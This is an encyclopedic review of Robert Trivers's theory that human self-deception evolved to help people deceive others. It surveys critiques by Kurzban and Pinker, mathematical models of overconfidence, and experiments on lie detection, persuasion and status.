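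Trivers died on 12 March 2026, aged 83, according to Sampi's *Morre Robert Trivers, um grande nome da ecologia comportamental* (2026). Pinker ranks him in an essay among the greatest evolutionary biologists since Darwin, and Maier's *Robert Trivers* (2026) quotes Pinker calling him one of "the great thinkers in the history of Western thought". Much of that praise is for Trivers's work on families, sex and reciprocity. Pinker is more guarded about the theory of self-deception, which he calls "powerful but overapplied" in his 2011 article.

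### What a sincere liar gains

Trivers returned to the idea several times and developed it at length with the psychologist William von Hippel in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). They argue that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others, and they list several ways it could help.

Suppose a man is selling a car with a failing gearbox. If he knows about the fault, he may hesitate or sound rehearsed when a buyer asks about it. If he sincerely thinks the car is sound, he can answer as an honest man would. He also has less mental work to do, because he only has to say what he thinks, while a liar has to remember both the truth and his story, keep the story consistent, and watch the buyer for suspicion. If the gearbox fails a week later, the buyer may be less angry with a seller who made an honest mistake than with one who cheated him.

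Von Hippel and Trivers add that self-deception can help people even when they aren't telling a particular lie. People who overrate themselves can show more confidence than their abilities warrant, and confidence brings social advantages. A seller who overrates his knowledge of cars will probably sound authoritative about every car on his lot, including the good ones he has no need to lie about.

These benefits depend on different facts about other people. Hiding the signs of a lie is useful only if listeners can detect those signs. Saving mental effort would help even with a listener who noticed nothing, and a lighter punishment matters only if the deception fails. Evidence against one benefit may therefore not count against the others.

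It is less obvious how a man can hide something from himself. If he knows about the gearbox, he can't be deceived, and if he doesn't know, he seems to have nothing to hide. Von Hippel and Trivers answer that he can bias how he handles evidence at several stages, some before he learns the truth. He can avoid taking the car to a mechanic. If he hears a grinding noise, he can blame the cold weather, and by summer he may have forgotten the time the car wouldn't go into third gear.

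Psychologists had already found biases of each kind, and von Hippel and Trivers cite many of their experiments. Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) had people test themselves for a fictitious medical condition with a strip of paper that never changed colour. Those who thought no change meant bad news waited longer for a result and were more likely to repeat the test. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one favourable to each side, and each group thought the study that supported its own view was better. Michael Conway and Michael Ross (1984) gave students a study-skills course that did little for their grades. Afterwards, the students remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, which made it look as though the course had worked.

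All three are examples of motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards a conclusion they want for reasons other than its truth. They show that people can deceive themselves, but not that this ability evolved for deceiving others, since the people in these experiments weren't trying to persuade anyone else.

Von Hippel and Trivers propose that when a person does have the unwelcome information, the mind keeps it separate from what the person consciously believes. They point to differences between conscious and unconscious memories, conscious and unconscious attitudes, and automatic and controlled mental processes. The seller might sincerely say that he trusts his car and still find reasons never to drive it far from home.

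### The press secretary

Kurzban's view of the brain as a set of specialised systems makes this separation easier to understand. In a 2010 book on hypocrisy, he compares the part of the mind that talks to other people to a government's press secretary. Her job is to make the government look good, and knowing about a scandal makes this harder. If nobody tells her about it, she can deny it sincerely, while the rest of the government can still act on the information.

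Kurzban's simpler argument, that specialised systems are bound to disagree, doesn't explain why the disagreements would mostly flatter the person. Poor coordination alone would produce embarrassing ones too. But if the speaking system receives mainly information useful for talking to others, most of the disagreements will be flattering. What a person says will then differ from what he does in a predictable direction, and both may serve his interests.

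Kurzban doesn't think "self-deception" describes this well. He thinks it is a mistake to look for a unified "self" that produces both a person's words and his actions. If he is right, the mind contains no single self that could be both deceiver and deceived, and one system lacks information that another has. Similarly, we wouldn't say that a government had deceived itself because it withheld information from its press secretary.

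Pinker uses the term "self-deception" only when the mind contains two representations of the same fact, one accurate and one distorted, and the part with the accurate version controls what the other part learns. Otherwise the person is merely wrong. If a thermostat reads too high and its owner compensates by turning it up, Pinker says, it would be gratuitous to say that anything has deceived itself. In a well-known experiment by Nicholas Epley and Erin Whitchurch, people tended to pick out a digitally beautified photograph of their own face as the real one. Pinker sees no evidence that they also had an accurate picture of their face somewhere in the brain, or that anything was suppressing it.

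By Pinker's standard, a seller who has never had his gearbox checked doesn't deceive himself, because no part of his mind contains the truth. Von Hippel and Trivers would say he does, since he avoided the evidence to keep a welcome belief. The choice of definition is partly a matter of taste, but whether the seller has the truth stored somewhere in his mind makes a practical difference. If he does, he can use it to avoid long drives, while a seller who never checked risks breaking down on the motorway.

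### Overconfidence without an audience

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) presents a mathematical model of how a flattering belief could raise fitness. Two individuals each decide whether to claim a resource worth r. If neither claims it, neither gains anything. If only one does, it takes the resource without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one takes the resource, so the winner ends up with r − c and the loser with −c.

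Each individual claims the resource if it thinks it is stronger than its rival. It misjudges the rival's strength by a random error, and it adds a fixed bias, k, to its estimate of its own strength. This bias is positive for an overconfident individual, zero for an accurate one, and negative for an underconfident one.

Suppose the prize is worth 10 and a fight costs each side 4. A weaker contestant that makes a claim gets 10 if its rival yields and loses 4 if the rival fights. If the rival yields with probability q, the average result is

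10q − 4(1 − q) = 14q − 4

This is positive when q is above 4/14, or about 29%. A contestant that correctly sees itself as weaker makes no claim and gets nothing, so one that wrongly thinks itself stronger does better if stronger rivals yield more than about 29% of the time.

Whether they do depends on how accurately the rivals see each other and themselves. Suppose one contestant has a strength of 50 and the other 45, and each is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the other by 10 points. If neither has a biased view of itself, the stronger contestant sees its rival as either a 55 or a 35, so it yields half the time. The weaker one then gains 3 on average by claiming the prize.

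If everyone becomes overconfident by 10 points, this opportunity disappears, because the stronger contestant now rates itself at 60, above either estimate of its rival, and always makes a claim. Overconfidence still helps, because it stops strong contestants from giving way. The weaker one rates itself at 55 and sees its rival as a 60 or a 40, so it fights half the time. Making a claim is therefore worth 10 minus half the cost of a fight to the stronger one, or 8 on average.

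Overconfidence also leads to hopeless fights. A contestant that adds 10 points to its own strength and takes 10 off its rival's will challenge a rival almost 20 points stronger, and will lose 4. A contestant slightly less confident than everyone else would avoid some of these fights, but would also give up some prizes it could have won from rivals nearly as strong as itself. If close contests are at least as common as very unequal ones, general overconfidence is stable as long as the lost prizes are worth more than the avoided fights. This requires r − c/2 to be greater than c, so r/c must be greater than 3/2. Johnson and Fowler give this threshold for errors of a fixed size, though their other results are less simple. The ratio in the example is 2.5, well above the threshold.

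| Cost of a fight over a prize of 10 | Populations that can be stable, with errors of a fixed size |
|---|---|
| Below 6.7 | Everyone overconfident |
| 6.7 to 30 | A mix of overconfident and underconfident; or everyone accurate, if errors are small |
| Above 30 | Everyone underconfident; or a mix of accurate and very underconfident, if errors are moderate |

Johnson and Fowler also simulated a more realistic version in which the errors vary in size along a bell curve. Overconfidence spreads whenever r/c is above about 0.7, so a prize of 10 can produce overconfident contestants even when a fight costs 14. Below this threshold, the population becomes underconfident, and accurate self-assessment is stable only at the threshold itself. Overconfidence spreads more easily if winning a fight costs less than losing one. The threshold falls to 0.45 when the winner's cost is a fifth of the loser's.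 Larger errors also produce a larger bias, so Johnson and Fowler predict the greatest overconfidence in unfamiliar situations, such as wars with foreign powers or investments in new technology.

Contestants in Johnson and Fowler's model can't see how confident their rivals are, so they can't bluff one another into giving way. The model is therefore no evidence for Trivers's mechanism, which requires an audience. Johnson and Fowler acknowledge that the model contains no bluffing and count this as an advantage, because it shows that overconfidence can be beneficial even if it deceives nobody else.

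The model doesn't clearly show that selection favours false beliefs either. Selection in the model favours bold behaviour, and a false belief is only one way to produce it. A contestant could judge its own strength accurately and claim the prize unless its rival seemed more than 10 points stronger. It would then behave exactly like one that overrates itself by 10 points and claims whenever it feels stronger.

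Pinker argues that deceiving yourself about your chances is a worse way to get yourself to take worthwhile risks than accepting lower odds. He imagines a venture that is worth trying even though it has only a 35% chance of success. Someone who acts only when he thinks his chances exceed 50% has to delude himself that they are 70%. Someone who acts whenever his chances exceed 30% can go ahead with an accurate view of them. The second approach seems better because people use the same belief for more than one purpose. For example, someone who always dresses too warmly could reset his thermometer to read 5 degrees too high. He would then dress correctly, but on a 30°F night the thermometer would read 35°F, and he would leave his potted plants out to freeze. Changing his rule about when to wear a sweater would solve the first problem without causing the second.

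Pinker aims this argument mainly at psychologists who say that optimism evolved because it motivates us. Johnson and Fowler partly answer it by arguing that a simple bias may be quicker, use fewer resources or be easier for selection to produce than a better rule. That could be true, since selection can only work with existing variation. But Pinker warns that if we excuse every poor design this way, we can explain anything.

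The argument doesn't apply to Trivers's theory, because a listener may respond to the belief itself. If knowing the truth makes the seller sound insincere, he can't get the same result by keeping an accurate belief and adopting the rule "sound sincere". So Pinker accepts the adaptive explanation only when there is someone to fool.

### When contestants can bluff

*The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016) adds bluffing to a similar contest. Each player has a fixed real strength between 0 and 1. Overconfidence raises the strength a player thinks it has, and bluffing raises the strength its neighbours see. A player claims a resource if it thinks it is stronger than its rival looks. If both players claim the resource, they fight, and the one with greater real strength wins. Players tend to copy how overconfident their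 more successful neighbours are and how much they bluff.

When bluffing was not punished, players who bluffed only a little died out first. Among the remaining heavy bluffers, the more overconfident then did better, and the population ended up with high levels of both bluffing and overconfidence.

Overconfidence would rise once bluffing was common because it cancels out the false impression a bluffing rival gives. Suppose a player with a strength of 0.5 meets a rival with a strength of 0.4 who bluffs by 0.3. The rival appears to have a strength of 0.7, so the stronger player gives way if it judges itself accurately. If it overrates itself by 0.3, it believes its strength is 0.8 and makes a claim. Discounting the rival's apparent strength by 0.3 would work just as well, but players in the model can't learn to do that.

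In another version, fights could expose bluffers, and a central authority punished exposed bluffers with some probability, which reduced their overconfidence and bluffing to the lowest levels in the population. Both traits became less common, and the population no longer settled on a single combination. Players with little of either trait coexisted with players who bluffed heavily and were moderately overconfident. Li and colleagues also added a bias that made every player see its rivals as weaker than they looked, which caused more fights and so exposed more bluffs. When this bias was strong and punishment was certain, overconfidence almost vanished. Bluffing was harder to eliminate, especially when each player had many neighbours.

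Bluffing consistently reached a higher level than overconfidence. Li and colleagues suggest that a bluffer benefits as soon as a rival backs down, whereas overconfidence may only lead a player into a fight. They also found that the strongest players evolved the most bluffing and overconfidence, since they can often take the prize unopposed and usually win if they have to fight. This doesn't fit the popular idea that it is mainly the weak who bluff.

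Raising the value of the prize relative to the cost of a fight had little effect on overconfidence in Li and colleagues' model, whereas it was decisive in Johnson and Fowler's. The models also differ in how strategies spread, whom players meet and what happens to bluffers, so their shared result that overconfidence can evolve is more informative than the exact conditions in either.

The new model does give players an audience, but it doesn't include the effect that Trivers described. Overconfidence and bluffing are separate numbers, so a player that sees itself accurately can bluff by 0.8 and show no sign of it. Only a fight can expose the bluff. To represent Trivers's idea, a model would have to make a bluff more likely to succeed when the bluffer believes it. Li and colleagues instead suggest that social life breeds overconfidence because overconfidence keeps a person from giving in to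 other people's bluffs.

### How well do people detect lies?

Trivers's argument assumes that listeners are good at catching liars, but in the laboratory most people do this poorly. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined the results of experiments with more than 24,000 people and found that participants could tell lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. Participants judged 61% of true statements to be true, but also 53% of lies.

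These figures suggest that if self-deception made a liar sound exactly like an honest person, listeners would believe him 61% of the time instead of 53%. For a lie that brings in 10 units when it succeeds, the average gain would be roughly 0.8 units. If the false belief did him more than 0.8 units of harm for every lie it supported, he would be worse off, unless it also saved him effort or reduced his punishment.

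Von Hippel and Trivers reply that laboratory experiments make lies too hard to detect. The liar is usually a stranger with little to lose, and the listener often watches a recording and can't ask questions. For most of human history, people lied mainly to those who knew them well, had plenty of time to question them, and could do them serious harm after discovering the lie. A 2003 review by DePaulo and colleagues offers some support. It found that many supposed signs of lying were weak or useless, but that signs were clearer when liars had a strong motive to succeed and when they were lying about something they had done wrong.

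A problem with this reply is that acquaintances can also catch a liar without relying on his manner. They can talk to witnesses, compare his story with last week's, or look in his hut for the missing meat. Sincerity doesn't help much against evidence like that. If our ancestors mostly caught liars this way, self-deception would have been useful chiefly for getting a lighter punishment, and the rest of the theory would be much weaker.

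The liars in the laboratory experiments generally knew that they were lying and still got away with it nearly half the time or more. This doesn't fit the argument that people are bad at detecting lies because liars already deceive themselves.

### What false beliefs cost

A person who believes his own lies may also act on them. In January 1982, Air Florida Flight 90 took off from Washington in a snowstorm, hit a bridge and crashed into the Potomac, killing 78 people. During the take-off run, the co-pilot had said several times that an instrument reading didn't look right, and the captain had dismissed this. Trivers and Huey Newton, a founder of the Black Panther Party, analysed the cockpit recording in a magazine article that year and blamed the captain's self-deception. His confidence might have impressed a passenger or an employer, but it didn't make an icy plane any safer to fly.

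A recording can't establish why the captain ignored the warning, and inexperience with snow might also explain it. But the case illustrates an objection to the whole theory, which is that evolution should select against people who are wrong about things that can kill them.

The usual reply is that selection depends on average effects, so a belief that brings small social gains every day can survive occasional disasters if they are rare enough. Johnson and Fowler add that we tend to notice overconfidence only when it fails, so we may overestimate the harm it does. They also allow that overconfidence, even if it was once adaptive, may do net harm in modern war, because the losses from fighting have grown relative to what it can win.

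Self-deception would do less damage if people kept two self-images, as Pinker suggests. The inflated one would be for other people, and the accurate one would keep the person in touch with reality. But someone who has avoided the evidence has no accurate self-image to protect them. We would therefore expect people to deceive themselves mostly about things where the truth has little practical use to them but other people's opinions matter a great deal. For example, they should be more likely to deceive themselves about whether they are generous than about whether ice will bear their weight.

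*It takes a thief to catch a thief* (2011), a commentary published alongside von Hippel and Trivers's article, suggests a less obvious cost of self-deception. People who can't see their own deceit are likely to lose some insight into other people's. A seller who has never admitted his own tricks to himself may fail to recognise them, and fall for them, when he buys a car. The commentary also criticises von Hippel and Trivers for dismissing the costs of self-deception in a couple of pages.

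This loss of insight is a particular problem for Trivers's theory, which relies on selection for better detection of deception. If self-deception makes people worse at detecting deception, it weakens the pressure that is supposed to have produced it. The two effects could balance at some intermediate level of self-deception, which would fit Trivers's original prediction of only "a degree" of it. But nobody knows how much insight people lose, and a person might understand other people's tricks perfectly well while missing his own.

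### Other uses, or none

Self-deception might also help a person without fooling anyone else. In *Protesting too much*, a commentary on the same article, McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec argue that von Hippel and Trivers ignore the moral discomfort people feel when they deceive. They propose that self-deception works as a signal to oneself. We can't observe our own character directly, so we infer it partly from what we say and do. A man worried about his drinking might announce every morning that he could stop whenever he liked, because hearing himself say so reassures him a little.

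McKay and colleagues think this explains why some self-deceptive statements have a ritual quality, and why self-deceivers often don't quite believe what they say. The second point is a problem for Trivers, because a liar who only half believes his story should still show some of the signs of lying. A friend who hears the morning announcement for the tenth time may well become more suspicious. Trivers's theory requires people to believe their own claims sincerely enough to convince others, and it isn't clear how often they do.

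Self-signalling explains how self-deception works in someone who already wants to think well of himself, but it doesn't explain why selection would produce a conscience that its owner can fool. One possible answer starts from Trivers's account of reciprocal altruism, in which guilt deters people from failing to return favours and so keeps them acceptable as partners. A person who could quieten his guilt with a few reassuring words might cheat now and then and still keep a reputation for having a conscience. Self-signalling and deceiving others could therefore be parts of one explanation.

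Self-deception may also have no function. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen argued in *The Spandrels of Self-Deception* (2007) that it is a by-product of other features of the human mind. A spandrel is the roughly triangular space left over when a builder puts a dome on arches. Artists may decorate it, but it is a by-product of the design.

Some familiar features of the mind could produce self-deception in this way. Gathering evidence takes effort, so people have to stop at some point, and they naturally stop when the answer seems satisfactory. They also turn away from unpleasant thoughts. Beliefs would be useless if they changed with every new observation, so people keep them when the evidence against them is weak. Together, these habits would make the seller too optimistic about his gearbox even if he intended to keep the car.

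This explanation needs no special machinery for self-deception, and the experiments on medical tests and the death penalty fit it at least as well as they fit Trivers's. Self-deception could still have a social function, even if it began as a by-product. If people who happened to believe their own stories got more out of others, selection could have strengthened the habit.

In *Reflections on self-deception*, their reply to the commentaries, von Hippel and Trivers considered ten questions from critics and concluded that none required major changes to the theory. That is a fair response to objections that mostly concern definitions or costs of unknown size, but a less satisfactory one to the by-product explanation, because in 2011 most of the evidence for self-deception came from people judging themselves or weighing evidence with no listener to convince.

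If self-deception is only a by-product of how people gather and weigh evidence, people should deceive themselves about as much whether or not they expect to have to persuade someone. If it evolved to help people deceive others, they should handle evidence in a more biased way when they are about to make a case to somebody, especially somebody hard to fool, and that bias should make them more persuasive.

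## Do people who deceive themselves persuade others better?

Trivers's theory is right only if people bias their beliefs before trying to persuade somebody and become more convincing as a result. Researchers can test these two claims separately. If the bias didn't make people more convincing, self-deception would have drawbacks but no social benefit. Sincerity could also be persuasive without people ever adjusting their beliefs to suit their audience, in which case there would be no self-deception to explain.

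### Getting ready to persuade

*Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion* (Smith, Trivers and von Hippel, 2017) reports an experiment that measured how people gathered information for a case they had been given to argue. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* describes the experiment. The 306 online participants watched short videos of a man called Mark and then wrote about him, for a bonus that depended on how persuasive they were. Some had to make him sound likeable and others unlikeable. Some saw him behave well in the early videos and badly in the later ones, and others saw the reverse. Participants could stop watching whenever they liked.

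Participants assigned to praise Mark stopped watching sooner if the early videos showed him behaving well. They also formed a higher opinion of him, and other participants found their essays more convincing.

It isn't clear that they were deceiving themselves. Someone who needs material for a flattering essay may stop looking once he has enough, and he will then think well of Mark because he has seen only Mark's good side. That material may also make his essay more convincing, whatever he believes.

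Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested people's beliefs about themselves. In a Munich laboratory, 288 people took a ten-minute intelligence test, and a computer ranked each of them against three others. Half then learned that they could earn €15 later by convincing interviewers that they had come in the top two of their group of four. Everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, under a payment rule that made honest answers the most profitable.

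The correct average is 50%. People who expected to be interviewed averaged 62.0% and the others averaged 57.8%, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049) that loses significance if we leave out one very pessimistic person in the comparison group. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4% (p = 0.006).

This is the clearest evidence that expecting to persuade people changes beliefs, because the participants stated their beliefs before they had argued for anything and would have lost money by boasting. Schwardmann and van der Weele also looked for signs that participants wanted to feel less guilty about lying, to enjoy the thought of having done well, or to seem consistent to the experimenter, and found none.

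In *Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2019), participants took a 30-question general-knowledge test. Half then wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and afterwards estimated their own scores, with prizes for accuracy. The other half estimated their scores first and then wrote the essay. Nobody knew about the later task until they had finished the earlier one.

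Among 600 people online, those who wrote the essay first underestimated their scores by 0.6 of a question, and the others underestimated theirs by 1.4. Trying to persuade people therefore raised the essay writers' estimates and brought them closer to their real scores. In a laboratory version with 100 students, the essay writers overestimated their scores by 1.3 questions and the others underestimated theirs by 1.6.

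Participants gave these estimates after writing the essay, so writing it may have influenced their answers. Their choice of feedback is more informative because they made it before writing the essay. In one version of the experiment, they could pick ten questions and find out whether they had answered them correctly.

| Group | Correct on the whole test | Correct on the ten questions they checked |
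|---|---|---|
| Online, accuracy first | 79% | 67% |
| Online, essay first | 80% | 80% |
| Laboratory, accuracy first | 67% | 62% |
| Laboratory, essay first | 63% | 75% |

Soldà and colleagues describe the difference between the groups as a biased search for good news. That fits the laboratory results, where the essay writers preferred to check questions they had got right. Online, however, the essay writers saw a fair sample of their answers, and the difference arose because people who wanted an accurate estimate sensibly checked the answers they were least sure of. Soldà and colleagues also predicted that letting people choose their feedback would widen the gap in confidence between the groups, but they found no clear evidence of this online.

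### Debaters who believe their side

University debating competitions assign people to one side of a question at random, so researchers can separate the effect of arguing for a view from people's reasons for holding it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international tournaments. They learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and answered questions just before the debate.

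One motion was to regret the introduction of free movement in the European Union. Debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone without border checks, which would help the case for the motion. Across all the motions, debaters on the supporting side rated factual claims that favoured their side about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that supporters of the motion would win the debates in other rooms. The side they argued had no clear effect on how they divided money between charities before the debate, and a small effect afterwards.

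The differences in belief persisted after an hour of listening to the other side. They didn't clearly shrink when the prize for an accurate answer rose from €5 to €50, and most of the difference in factual beliefs remained the next day. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias about the facts, but were just as biased about which side would win.

Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in several ways in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, and the main results held. When they allowed for the debaters' beliefs at the start of the tournament, for example, the difference in factual beliefs fell only from 7.2 points to 6.2. They didn't run a new experiment, so their results don't show whether other debaters would behave the same way.

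It did raise a question about whether both sides change their minds equally. Supporters of the motion moved 9 points towards it from their answers at the start, while opponents hardly moved. Schwardmann and colleagues had concluded that both sides shifted equally, but they used the tournament judges' beliefs as a neutral standard instead of the debaters' starting answers. The starting answers aren't a perfect standard either, because the debaters answered different factual questions at the two times.

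Schwardmann and colleagues found effects that, averaged over their three measures, were about a fifth as large as those in earlier laboratory studies. They suggest this is because laboratory researchers choose topics on which people are easily swayed, and because journals prefer to publish large effects. In one of those earlier studies, Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) had pairs of people negotiate a settlement in an imaginary lawsuit. The pairs disagreed more about what was fair if they knew which side they were on before they read the evidence. When Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner repeated the experiment in 2019, the effect was about half the original size.

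The effects may be smaller than the early studies suggested, but people do seem to bias their beliefs when they need to persuade others.

### A motive or a side effect?

The judges know the organisers chose each debater's side at random, so a debater's sincerity shouldn't impress them much. The debaters' beliefs shifted towards their assigned side anyway. One possible reason is that they had spent 15 minutes looking for arguments and, on average, thought of almost one more for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance explains 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence.

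The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved to produce arguments that persuade other people, which would explain this. A person who looks for arguments on one side will find more for that side, and may then forget how one-sided the search was. His belief changes as a by-product of preparing his case, even if the change doesn't help him persuade anyone. Schwardmann and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from Trivers's.

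Much older research also shows that when people argue for a view, it can change their own opinions. Psychologists traditionally explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, which people relieve by changing the beliefs. The discomfort should be greater when people freely choose to argue for something they oppose, because they can't blame the experimenter. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Their study was a registered replication, in which researchers commit to a plan before collecting data.

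People who wrote an essay against their own views changed their opinions no more when they felt free to refuse than when they had little choice. But their opinions were closer to the essay's position than those of people who wrote about something neutral. *When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024), a reply to critics, says that the result doesn't disprove dissonance theory and that the study aimed only to test whether one major type of experiment could be repeated.

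The result fits a simple explanation, that people are swayed by arguments they have just come up with. This may even explain the Munich experiment, since participants who knew about the interview could have started rehearsing reasons to think they had done well.

People also deceive themselves when they have nobody to persuade. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, participants who knew nothing about the interviews overrated their chances by 8 points in the first experiment and 4 in the second. Those who expected to be interviewed overrated theirs by 12 and 11 points. So roughly two fifths to two thirds of the overconfidence was present even when participants had nobody to persuade.

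*The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* reports a similar result for people who had the answers to a test in front of them and then predicted their scores on later tests. Those with a strong general tendency to deceive themselves expected 6.6 on the first later test and scored 4.8. They overestimated their scores on the second too, but by the third the gap was too small to be significant. A separate measure of how much people try to impress others was unrelated to their overestimates. This analysis involved only 19 people. Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely, who co-wrote the study, also co-wrote a 2012 paper that its journal retracted in 2021 because of fabricated data, so an independent replication would be particularly useful.

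Von Hippel and Trivers claim only that self-deception evolved through its effects on others, so their theory allows for people deceiving themselves in private. The Munich results don't fit the simplest by-product explanation, in which an audience makes no difference. But a version in which an audience matters because it makes people rehearse a case is still plausible.

### Does believing it help?

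Confident people may make a good impression because they are also attractive or talkative. An experimenter has to change confidence at random to find out whether confidence itself is persuasive. Schwardmann and van der Weele did this by giving contestants unreliable feedback on their test performance just before the interviews.

Each contestant saw a ball drawn from a virtual urn. The urn held 15 black balls and 5 red ones for contestants in the top two, and 5 black and 15 red for the rest. Someone who started 60% confident of being in the top two should become about 82% confident after seeing a black ball and 33% after a red one. Because a quarter of the balls were misleading, some people with the same result ended up with very different beliefs purely by luck.

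The contestants then met four interviewers, one at a time, and told each one in a single sentence how likely they were to be in the top two. The interviewers had a few seconds to study them and could earn money by judging them correctly. Interviewers rated contestants who had seen a black ball 5.7 points higher on a 100-point scale than contestants with the same real result who had seen a red one (p = 0.02). Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the rating by an estimated 0.32 points.

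Some of this effect came from what the contestants said, since those who claimed a higher probability also received higher ratings. A liar could get the same advantage by claiming a high probability without believing it. But among contestants who claimed the same probability, those who were privately more confident still received higher ratings, so raters probably responded to signs of confidence in the face or voice, the kind of signs Trivers's argument depends on.

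The likely benefit of self-deception in this experiment is small. The prospect of an interview raised people's confidence by 4 to 6 points. If each point of confidence adds 0.32 points to their rating, that would raise the rating by 1 or 2 points out of 100. The evidence is also limited, because the main analysis covers 96 contestants, of whom only about 24 would have seen a misleading ball.

A black ball is real evidence of success, so a contestant who becomes more confident after seeing one is reasoning correctly. The experiment shows that genuine confidence is persuasive, but it doesn't show that confidence is equally persuasive when people have had to talk themselves into it. Someone who half suspects he did badly may still reveal his doubt.

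Trivers's theory also predicts that private belief will matter more when listeners are good at spotting lies. To test this, Schwardmann and van der Weele gave some interviewers a three-minute lesson on the signs of lying. By chance, very few of the contestants these interviewers met had received misleading news, so it was hard to separate the effect of confidence from that of ability. Taken at face value, the results suggest that the trained interviewers recognised real ability and ignored confidence, but Schwardmann and van der Weele don't think the data can support a conclusion.

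The other experiments on persuasion are harder to interpret. In the online study by Soldà and colleagues, reviewers guessed that people who wrote their essay first had scored about half a question higher than the others. In the laboratory study, the difference was about one question but wasn't statistically significant. Reviewers didn't rate the essays of people who wrote first as more convincing in either study.

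Soldà and colleagues then used the order of the tasks to estimate the effect of belief on persuasion. They pooled the online and laboratory participants who chose their own feedback, and concluded that each additional question a participant believed they had got right made reviewers' guesses 0.6 of a question higher. The effect was not significant in the online data alone.

This calculation assumes that the order of the tasks affected reviewers only by changing what the writers believed, which is doubtful because the essay writers had also seen better feedback. A student who has learned that eight of his ten answers were right can mention that in his essay, and it may impress reviewers whatever he believes about the rest of the test.

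In the debating competitions, judges gave higher scores to speakers whose beliefs happened to match their side, but the association was tiny and fell just short of statistical significance. Brunetti and colleagues couldn't check it because the public data leave out individual scores to protect the debaters' privacy.

The evidence that people bias their beliefs before trying to persuade others is much stronger than the evidence that the bias helps them succeed. A second Munich experiment found the bias again, and so did an independent reanalysis of the debating data. The best evidence that the bias makes people more persuasive is one moderately sized experiment that manipulated speakers' confidence using real information.

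### Confidence and status

Becoming an admired member of a group is a larger benefit than persuading a stranger for a few seconds. *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence* (2012), by the psychologist Cameron Anderson and colleagues, reported six studies of this benefit. Overconfident people gained higher status, both in groups that had just met and in groups that worked together for longer. They also behaved in ways that made them look competent, such as talking more and sounding sure of themselves. When the researchers encouraged people to want status, those people rated their own abilities more highly.

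These findings match both halves of Trivers's theory, though the studies measured status rather than persuasion. But someone with an accurate view of himself could also talk a lot and sound confident, so the studies don't show that self-deception is necessary to gain status.

*Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* (Lamba and Nityananda, 2014) followed 73 first-year students in London who met in small tutorial groups. After their first tutorial, the students predicted their own and each other's grades for the next assignment, and earned £1 for every correct prediction. Almost none had known each other before starting university three weeks earlier.

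Students who overrated themselves also tended to be overrated by the rest of their group. After allowing for real performance, the correlation was 0.31 for grades and 0.42 for ranks. Six weeks later, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.47, so the effect hadn't weakened as the students got to know each other.

Lamba and Nityananda measured self-deception as the difference between the grade a student predicted and the grade that student got. But a single grade is a poor measure of ability. A bright student who speaks well in the tutorial might expect an A, then have a bad week and get a C. She and her classmates would all have overestimated her grade without any deception. Cases like this could produce a correlation between how much students overrate themselves and how much others overrate them, even if people judged themselves fairly. The same correlation also means that students who underrated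 themselves tended to be underrated by others, which is hard to see as a benefit of self-deception.

The study also bears on whether self-deceivers are easier to fool. At the first session, students who overestimated their own grades tended to overestimate other people's. The pattern didn't appear for ranks, and by week six it had disappeared for grades too. It may only mean that some new students expected generous marking and so predicted high grades for everyone.

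Soldà and colleagues cite a study by Sean Murphy and others that followed 894 schoolboys for two school years. Boys who were overconfident about their sporting ability became more popular over time. This makes it less likely that popularity simply caused the overconfidence, though another quality, such as cheerfulness, could have caused both.

Mercier told Scientific American that overconfidence may backfire in the long run. A 2019 study by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues suggests that this depends on how people express it. Overconfident people made a better first impression than cautious ones. Once observers learned how badly the overconfident people had performed, those who had made explicit claims came off worse than the cautious people, but those who had shown confidence only in their manner still came off better. A confident manner is harder to hold against people, since they can say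 they never promised anything.

### From persuasion to evolution

Even a large effect on persuasion wouldn't show that self-deception evolved to help people persuade others, because these experiments measure what a belief does for students and online workers today, not what it did for their ancestors' fitness. Reading, for example, helps people in job interviews, but writing is too recent for natural selection to have shaped the brain for reading.

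Natural selection would also have responded to the harm false beliefs do, which most of these experiments keep very small. The debaters' bias cost them about €2 on average when the prize for an accurate answer was €50. The harm can grow when people act on their beliefs, as Babcock's negotiators did. Among pairs who knew their side before reading the evidence, 28% failed to reach a settlement, compared with 6% who learned it afterwards, and failure cost both sides money. A biased belief may help someone argue better and still leave him worse off, because his opponent is biased too.

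People could also learn the habit during their own lives. A salesman who notices that he sells more of the products he likes may start looking for things to like about the others. In that case natural selection would have given him a general ability to learn from success, and his work would have taught him to deceive himself.

A stronger test would measure whether people adjust their self-deception to their audience. If self-deception evolved to hide the signs of lying, people should deceive themselves more before facing a skilled interviewer than a naive one, and less when the listener can easily look up the facts. The Munich experiment couldn't have tested this even if the news had been properly randomised, because the contestants didn't know that some interviewers had been trained. A simple change would be to tell them before they state their beliefs. A positive result wouldn't rule out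 that people learn to make this adjustment, but it would be hard to explain if self-deception were just a side effect of rehearsing a case.

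## When does hypocrisy pay, and why is it condemned?

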